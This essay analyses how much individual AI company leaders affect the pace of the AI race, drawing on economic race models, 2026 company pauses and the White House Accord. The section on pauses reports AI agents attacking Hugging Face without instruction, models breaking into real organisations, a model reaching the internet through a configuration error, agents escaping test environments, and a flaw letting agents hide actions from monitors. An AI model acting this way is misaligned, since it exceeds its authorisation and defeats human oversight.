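The two men with the firmest control of their companies also made the most abrupt large bets on AI. But a founder with secure voting control can move fast in any direction. From 2021, Zuckerberg used that control to spend tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4. Investors could not outvote him, but they sold their shares, and he cut 11,000 jobs after Meta's stock lost most of its value in 2022.

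### The removal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, and formally nobody could overrule them. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

Over the weekend the board named two successors, first Murati and then Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch. Brockman resigned. Microsoft offered him and Altman a new research group, with jobs for any colleagues who followed. By Monday night more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had voted to remove him, signed it too. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed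 him lost their seats.

Even people who distrusted Altman had reason to want him back, so support for his return did not necessarily mean he was irreplaceable. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and its collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models for its own products. Murati supported Altman's return, yet she later described him as someone who would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

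Employees had both loyalty and money as reasons to sign that weekend, so their signatures don't show which mattered more. The best evidence that Altman mattered personally is that neither successor satisfied the staff, although Murati was an insider who could have continued the same business. But the board explained so little that employees could not know whether their share sale would go ahead under anyone else. Offering them a new chief executive and a guaranteed sale would have been a fairer test of whether Altman himself mattered to them.

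Altman's ability to keep his job is also weak evidence of his effect on the pace. If he and most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, which had rights to OpenAI's technology, the same people would have resumed much the same work after a few months of disruption. The directors also spoke to Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership. That might have made more difference, because it would have combined two of the leading developers under a man who had held back a chatbot the year before. One former executive testified that the directors considered the merger "extremely briefly", and the news infuriated many OpenAI employees. The board probably could not have carried it out even if it had wanted to, because most of the staff were ready to leave.

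## What race models say about one developer's speed or restraint

If OpenAI's board had merged the company with Anthropic in November 2023, the race would have lost one of its leading developers. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much such a loss delays the remaining firms, using mathematical models in which each firm chooses its best speed given what its rivals do. In these models, one firm's importance depends largely on how the others react when it leaves or slows down, and economists disagree about that reaction.

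### A patent race between three firms

In the simplest models, several firms pursue the same invention and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. Each firm succeeds at a constant rate, so a firm with a rate of 0.2 a year would need five years on average if it worked alone. When firms work independently, their rates add up, and the expected wait for the first success is one divided by the combined rate. Three firms at 0.2 have a combined rate of 0.6, so the expected wait is about 1.67 years.

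If one of the three drops out, the new wait depends on the other two.

| What the other two firms do | Rate of each | Expected wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 0.25 | 2.0 years | 4 months |
| Hold steady | 0.20 | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| Ease off | 0.18 | 2.8 years | 13 months |

In every row, the firm that leaves was doing a third of the work, but the delay from its departure is three times as long if the others slow down as if they speed up. If the others rose to 0.3, there would be no delay, so the firm would be completely replaceable.

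Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for all its research at the start. An extra rival lowers a firm's chance of winning but not its costs, so each firm spends less when it has more rivals. When a rival leaves, the remaining firms spend more and speed up. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assumed instead that firms pay a running cost until one of them wins, which reversed the result. A fast rival shortens the time everyone has to pay, so each firm can afford to spend at a higher rate. When that rival leaves, the others spend less and slow down.

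An example with invented numbers shows the rough size of these reactions. Suppose a firm must quadruple its spending to double its rate, firms discount future money at 5 per cent a year, and the prize is just big enough for three firms to choose a rate of 0.2 each. If one leaves, the other two speed up to about 0.22 each in Loury's model, for a wait of 2.3 years. In Lee and Wilde's model, they slow to about 0.18 each, for a wait of 2.8 years. The departure delays the invention in both cases. Both papers find that fewer firms means a later arrival, provided that firms don't react too strongly to each other.

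AI developers sign contracts for chips and buildings years ahead, as in Loury's model, and pay for staff and electricity as they go, as in Lee and Wilde's. The models' constant rate of success fits AI less well, because it implies that a firm with five years of work behind it is no closer to the invention than one that started yesterday. AI developers build on their earlier AI models, and everyone can see roughly who is ahead.

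### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which hurrying can cause a disaster, whereas in a patent race it only wastes money. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

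If capability matters little relative to skimping on safety (a small μ), a weak team can overtake a strong one just by skimping, so the risk of disaster is high. Enmity between teams (e) also raises the risk, and extra teams usually do too. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. When μ and e both equal 1, that chance is 50 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with three.

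What the teams know about each other matters too. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability counts for a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), capability counts for little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to take risks. But full knowledge is the most dangerous case only in the first row. When everyone knows both teams' capabilities, the leader needs just enough speed to make a challenge pointless, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.8 ahead succeeds safely 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a leader that is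 0.1 ahead.

A launch shows rivals how capable a developer is, and its effect should depend on what they learn. A later model, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, finds that revealing capabilities can reduce the risk, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. By the same logic, a launch that shows two developers to be level should make both hurry. Armstrong and his co-authors can't estimate by how many months, because their model doesn't include time, so cutting safety in it affects who wins but not when.

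### Research shares and arrival dates

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models the timing of a future "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share x of its computing power to making its models more capable and 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

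Gan assumes that every developer's computing power doubles every six months, whatever it does with it, and that quadrupling the computing power in research only doubles the pace. AI also helps with the research, which is ten times as productive at the end of the period as at the beginning. At a share of 50 per cent the takeoff takes 18 months. For any other share, the arrival time T in months follows from

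2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent multiplies the last term by 1.41 and delays arrival by about four months, from 18 to 22.1 months. The delay is this short because of diminishing returns and the growth in computing power. If computing power stayed constant, the same cut would delay arrival to about 25 months.

The growth also limits the delay. A developer that permanently halves its research share has the same computing power for research as it would have had six months earlier at the full share. In this model, the cut can therefore never delay it by more than six months, however long the takeoff lasts.

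Gan assumes that safety researchers learn at a steady rate per month, which makes delay useful in the model. A slower developer reaches each dangerous level of capability with more safety knowledge, though it also spends longer at that level. If researchers learned nothing over time, slowing down would only lengthen the time spent at dangerous levels, and nobody in the model would want to do it.

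### Why the developers hurry

In Gan's model, three developers hurry partly because arriving early improves their odds of winning a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. They also hurry because a catastrophe would ruin all three, but each considers only its own loss and so ignores two-thirds of the harm to the group when it speeds up. Gan calculates what would happen without one or both of these incentives.

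| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both incentives to hurry | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Developers count the full danger from their own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One research share set for all, to maximise their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the total reduction needed to reach the joint optimum. If developers already count the full danger, removing the contest cuts the risk from 33 to 6 per cent, which is only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. Because the incentives multiply each other, the contest's share depends on which incentive is removed first, so it would be misleading to say that the contest causes 91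 per cent of the problem.

These numbers describe a scenario, and the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. The model therefore takes the intensity of the race as given and can't be evidence for it. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, developers would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates don't assume a fast takeoff, so they should be lower than his figure, but his calibration wouldn't work for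 anyone who applied them to a takeoff.

When a fourth developer joins, each puts 95 per cent into research, the most the model allows, and the takeoff shortens from 18 months to 14.6. When one of the three leaves instead, the remaining two ease off, as in Lee and Wilde's model. Each puts in 11 per cent, and the takeoff lasts 27.7 months. Losing a developer changes the takeoff's length almost three times as much as gaining one, because developers that already race at half their capacity have limited room to go faster.

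In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, so when a company leaves, its chips disappear too. In reality, its rivals would try to buy them. Gan also assumes in these comparisons that the number of developers doesn't affect the total danger at a given research share. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, its research share can fall as the number of developers grows.

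### When one developer holds back

Gan then fixes one developer's research share at a low level and lets the other two adjust. The arrival times in this table follow from his formula, and the other figures are his own.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share | Rivals arrive after | Catastrophe risk if one developer holds back | Catastrophe risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
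| None held back | 50% | 18 months | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | about 20 months | 57% | 6% |

A developer that almost gives up capability research delays its rivals by about two months. If all three developers limited themselves to 5 per cent, the takeoff would last 33 months, but if only one did, the other two would arrive less than a month late.

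When one of three equal developers nearly stops, the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the fall comes from that developer's own work no longer being dangerous rather than from its rivals slowing down, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent if the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent. This result depends on Gan's assumption that each developer produces a third of the danger. If the danger comes mainly from whichever developer is ahead, one that slows down while two others race on would achieve much less.

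When one developer holds back a little, its rivals could speed up, especially if there are many of them. Its restraint moves each rival's chance of winning closer to even, so a further gain in speed changes that chance more. But each rival also expects a larger payoff already, so the same gain in odds is worth proportionally less. Gan shows that for small amounts of restraint, the second effect is larger and rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake, where N is the number of developers and the stake is what each keeps without winning. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times the stake, and the ratio in Gan's baseline is exactly three. With five, it has to be more than 15 times the stake, or the rivals speed up.

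Gan probably overstates how much a developer loses by holding back, because he leaves out the money it earns from customers during the takeoff. A company that moved chips from research to paying users would earn more of that money. He also holds safety research at 5 per cent of computing power in these comparisons. When he raises it to 25 per cent for everyone, the developers respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. He therefore expects that safety audits without speed limits, such as those in September's White House Accord, will not slow the race.

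He does find one way to slow the race without limiting anyone's research. If every developer published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and the reward for speed would vanish. One company publishing alone wouldn't have this effect, because its rivals could use its findings and keep their own secret. Meta's release of Llama 2's weights in 2023 is closer to one company publishing alone.

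### Rivals that can respond

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. They model firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people across a wide range of mental work. If convincing evidence shows that one firm will move more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This conflicts with Gan less than it seems to, because Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues assume that being first is enormously valuable, and rivals in Gan's model also slow down when the prize is large enough.

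The Chicago economists also find that when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race, even though each expects that achieving AGI would do it more harm than good. A firm that stayed out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes the outcome safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are more than the critical number. Whether a billion dollars from an investor made the outcome safer would then depend on how many rivals the company has.

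Firms in both models choose their course once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed or pause at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk rises or stays the same as the firm gets further above it. During a pause, existing AI models remain dangerous until the threshold catches up.

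Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if they race, and that safety advances at half their top speed. If they keep to the safety threshold instead, profits grow by 10 per cent a year without any risk. Racing forever is then worse for both if it carries a risk of disaster of more than about 10 per cent a year. One firm might still be tempted to race while the other holds back, so Fudenberg and Koh also check which behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Both firms race if the risk is low enough. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Under pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold, and a firm that is behind races until it catches up.

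At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other. One executive could probably matter most here. Fudenberg and Koh don't model announcements, but a chief executive could plausibly move both firms from racing to pacing by announcing restraint, provided rivals believed the announcement.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the other firm can't see it. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. OpenAI's long internal use of GPT-4 suggests that such delays are realistic. The finding appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their safety level once and can't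 respond to a rival's move. When firms can respond, seeing what their rivals do also lets them reward restraint.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes instead that a firm that stops can never start again, and that the danger comes from advancing the technology rather than from using what already exists. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where one more step would raise a firm's profits by a smaller proportion than the added risk of disaster, even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there can count on the other to follow, which makes restraint by one firm far more effective than in Gan's model.

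If news of a stop travels very slowly, however, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news rules out these equilibria but tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival would never stop, whatever happened. With too little trust, even two sensible firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and only much faster news restores an early stop.

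The models therefore give different predictions of what happens when one firm slows down or leaves:

| Model | Assumption behind the result | Response of the other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Loury | Firms pay for all their research at the start | Speed up |
| Lee and Wilde | Firms pay until somebody wins | Ease off |
| Gan | Each firm picks one research share, and a head start improves its odds | Slow down if the prize is large enough, otherwise speed up |
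| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Being first is enormously valuable, and speed takes resources from safety | Slow down |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Firms can see each other and change speed at any time | Catch up, then pause if pacing is the equilibrium |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Stopping is final and rivals see it at once | Stop too, once the technology is dangerous enough |

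The models differ partly in their assumptions about how AI companies pay for research and what they can win. But the largest differences in their results come from whether rivals can see restraint and respond to it during the race. In Gan's model, racing leads to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, partly because developers have no opportunity to slow down in response to a rival's restraint.

### People, mistakes and customers

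None of these models represents individual people. The firms in each model share the same aims, and every team in Armstrong and colleagues' race has the same level of enmity. With two ignorant teams and μ equal to 1, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. This calculation makes both teams more hostile, so it does not show the effect of one founder's hostility. A model of Musk's fear of DeepMind, or of Altman's willingness to overrule his colleagues, would need firms with different aims.

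The firms in these models also make few mistakes. In Loury's model, for instance, they correctly anticipate how fast their rivals will go. In most of the models, a misleading rumour about a rival, such as the one Altman heard in 2022, cannot speed up the race. Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest to allowing this, because its firms may wrongly suspect that a rival will never stop.

The models' biggest omission for the study of launches is that a launch like ChatGPT's can't reveal demand, because firms know the value of the prize from the start. The invented patent race gives an idea of what such a discovery might do. If a launch convinces all three firms that the prize is worth twice as much as they thought, the expected wait falls from 20 months to about 14 in Loury's version and to about 10 in Lee and Wilde's. That speedup is slightly smaller than the delay from losing one of the three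 firms. Gan's developers have less room to react, and would arrive only 3.4 months earlier even if their prize tripled.

A launch can also reduce uncertainty about safety, which gives rivals a reason to wait for it. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms may deploy too early to gain an advantage, or too late because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiment. If every firm is waiting for another to go first, one executive's decision to launch could matter a great deal, even if the company's technology is no better than its rivals'. Neither Google nor Anthropic said it held back a chatbot in 2022 to learn from a rival's launch.

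## Executives who try to slow down

In 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic halted training runs, held back finished models and asked their competitors to slow down too. A chief executive can postpone a training run far more easily than bring one forward. Slowing the whole field is harder, because competitors may lose customers if they ignore a popular launch but may gain some if they ignore a pause.

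### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. The policy had included a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

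A company that pauses while its rivals are level with it gives them the lead, and dangerous models still appear. But if every company pauses only when it is well ahead, none will pause in a close race. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay, calls this a pledge that Anthropic never has to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse.

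### Pauses after accidents

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, although nobody had told them to. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to Axios, the pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI planned to deploy.

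Anthropic also disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August it wrote that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their closed test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to move between systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed on 1 October.

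In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| What the company paused (2026) | Length | Trigger | Rivals' releases around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for deployment, August | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face | xAI's Grok 4.6 |
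| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier training, summer | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests | xAI's Grok 4.6 |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its best models, from 20 September | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date | Poor results in internal tests | Google's Gemini 4 models; Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
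| Anthropic: general release of some new models, autumn | Until it detects misuse better | Company's choice | Google's Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model, from November | At least six weeks | Company's choice | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |

The first three pauses are weak evidence of whether executives want a slower race, because almost any chief executive would stop a system that had just attacked another company, if only for fear of lawsuits and regulators. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, though its largest run may have been delayed for longer. These pauses may have delayed OpenAI's work by about a month, and the field by less, since its rivals kept going.

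OpenAI had more choice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. No outside accident forced the decision, and the company could have released the model to a few customers with tight restrictions. But the model had failed a test that matters to any potential customer, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait.

### Amodei's essay and the answers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

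Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when some researchers called for one. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so safety researchers could not have learned much from studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so, rather than stopping training.

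He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and finally governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, so its September promise covered inspection but did not require it to slow down.

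Altman agreed within days that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support, as Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons, ETV Bharat reported.

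Altman matched the least demanding part of the plan, access for evaluators, which takes up staff time and may expose trade secrets but need not delay a model. None of the four offered a limit on speed. Competition law may be part of the reason. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support, because rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel.

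The governments whose help Amodei wanted were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company for four layers of control:

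- systems that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that makes sure those systems work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings, and it contains nothing about the pace of development. The signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may already raise antitrust concerns. The text also says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

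Amodei's essay may have influenced the accord, whose outside auditor resembles the evaluators he had proposed less than three weeks earlier. But the summer's accidents would have pushed the White House in the same direction without him. Either way, his request for supervision got much further than his request for a slower pace.

### A delay by choice

Anthropic's next step was to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training until January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) stresses that no security incident or specific threat prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

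The company also moved technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to safety and security work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that dozens had already moved and more than 100 others, including some of the most senior, were following. The February policy did not obviously require any of this, because it made a pause depend on a significant lead, and Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

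How much the delay slows the field depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay means the next level of capability arrives six weeks later. If it is two weeks ahead, a rival gets there first, two weeks later than Anthropic would have. If it is behind, the delay doesn't slow the field. So an executive can delay the frontier by at most the length of the company's lead, unless rivals also slow down.

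It isn't clear that Anthropic was ahead in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) lists four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, which will recover some of the lost time. The likely result is a one-time shift of zero to six weeks.

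A less prominent measure in the same announcement could in principle change the pace of development. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait delays the use of each new model to help build the next, which a delay before launch does not.

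Suppose a developer needs 120 days to get from one model to the next and can do nothing useful without the newest model. Waiting 14 days to use that model would then lengthen every cycle by 12 per cent, and waiting 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75 per cent. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. But the wait recurs with every generation, so its effect accumulates, whereas the six-week delay happens once.

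### Releasing to defenders first

Staged release, in which a company gives a model to selected users before everyone else, is a middle option between launching the model and holding it back. Anthropic took this approach in April by giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla used its access to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with the previous model.

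*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) models when such a head start is worthwhile. A developer chooses how many weeks defenders have the new AI model to themselves. Attackers need to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. Defenders need to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, which users take about nine weeks to install. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on which AI model that side is using. A step with a 0.25 chance takes four weeks on average.

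The weekly chances for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, give these average times for a single flaw:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers have a working exploit after | Defenders ship a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving everyone the model speeds up both sides but doubles the attackers' lead, from about one and a half weeks to three. Withholding it from everyone leaves their lead unchanged. Defenders get ahead only if they have early access. The table omits a second route for attackers, who can study a published fix to work out which flaw it closes. Landolt and colleagues include that route in their full model and still find that early access for defenders is best.

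With two flaws to repair, the researchers' best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. With one flaw, it is 12 weeks. The head start should be longer when the new model is a bigger improvement, and shorter when waiting costs the developer more. Nobody outside the company knows that cost, so the researchers tried a range of values. The weekly chances are also uncertain, because they come from five simulated experts, all versions of GPT-5.1. When the researchers varied the estimates, early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, so the results support some head start much more strongly than they support 24 weeks in particular.

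The model includes only one developer, but a head start protects nobody once a rival releases something comparable. A head start of 168 days from 7 April would have lasted until 22 September, but by June the US government was already asking OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. Defenders outside Anthropic therefore had less than 12 weeks, at most half the recommended time. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and that Amodei believes this probably used up much of a lead of several months.

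Staged release fits Musk's view that companies can withhold capabilities even if research won't slow, since the developer keeps its own access throughout.

### Motive and matching

Many critics doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race in September and preparing to sell shares, and argues that the industry should not police itself. A leader gains from any rule that makes it harder for rivals to catch up. Freedom Bunker relays a related complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, that rules written for companies with large legal teams let incumbents shut out everyone else.

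Tech Trenches focuses on the six-week delay. Outsiders never saw the original start date for training and won't see when it begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and two more models came out ten days before the company's shares began trading. The share price rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

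The same essay contains the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the decision among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors, which was unlikely to help sell shares. Anthropic had therefore decided on the delay at least five weeks before the public announcement, though the announcement may well have been good publicity.

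Amodei defends acting alone by arguing that rivals copy what they can see. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading "also accelerates the field". His account is self-interested, but Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with it.

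Rivals can match a pause only if they notice it. The delay had been in the prospectus for five weeks, but Altman and Brockman responded only after the essay of 30 November, within hours of its publication. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, which falls far short of postponing a training run. The day before the essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap, as Constantin notes, which gives little reason to think that Google was about to slow down.

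Rivals also need to be able to check a promise before they rely on it. Amodei argues that evaluators inside a company can do this "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In a pilot review at OpenAI, the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

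In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds that Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in but don't give them the employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company would also want to keep its training schedule secret, and an evaluator who can't see that schedule can't tell Altman or Hassabis whether Anthropic really waited until January.

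## Launches that reset earlier races: HMS Dreadnought and Sputnik

Governments in earlier technology races also struggled to tell whether a rival was keeping to its schedule. In 1909, Britain doubled its planned order for battleships because it suspected Germany of building faster than it admitted. Half a century later, the United States prepared for hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. The first scare followed the British battleship HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, and the second followed the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which went into orbit in 1957. Both races were already under way by then, although people often say that these two products started them.

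### Fisher's battleship

Since 1889, British policy had been to keep a navy at least as strong as the next two combined. Germany began to challenge that lead with two laws, passed in 1898 and 1900, that committed the country to a fleet of 38 battleships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Navy Office, got both laws through parliament.

Most battleships of the time had four 12-inch guns and many smaller ones. At long range, gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed, but they couldn't easily tell the splashes of different guns apart. A ship whose main guns were all the same size would solve that problem and need fewer kinds of ammunition. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, notes that an Italian designer, Vittorio Cuniberti, and an American naval officer, Homer Poundstone, both published versions of this idea in 1903. Congress authorised two such ships in March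 1905, and Japan began one, the Satsuma, that May. But Japan ran short of 12-inch guns and gave the Satsuma only four of the planned twelve, according to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*.

Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy, in October 1904. Within months, a committee he chaired chose a design for a battleship with ten 12-inch guns and, for the first time in a battleship, steam turbines. The Portsmouth dockyard began building the ship, HMS Dreadnought, on 2 October 1905 and had it at sea for trials a year later. Large warships normally took two years, according to Ross.

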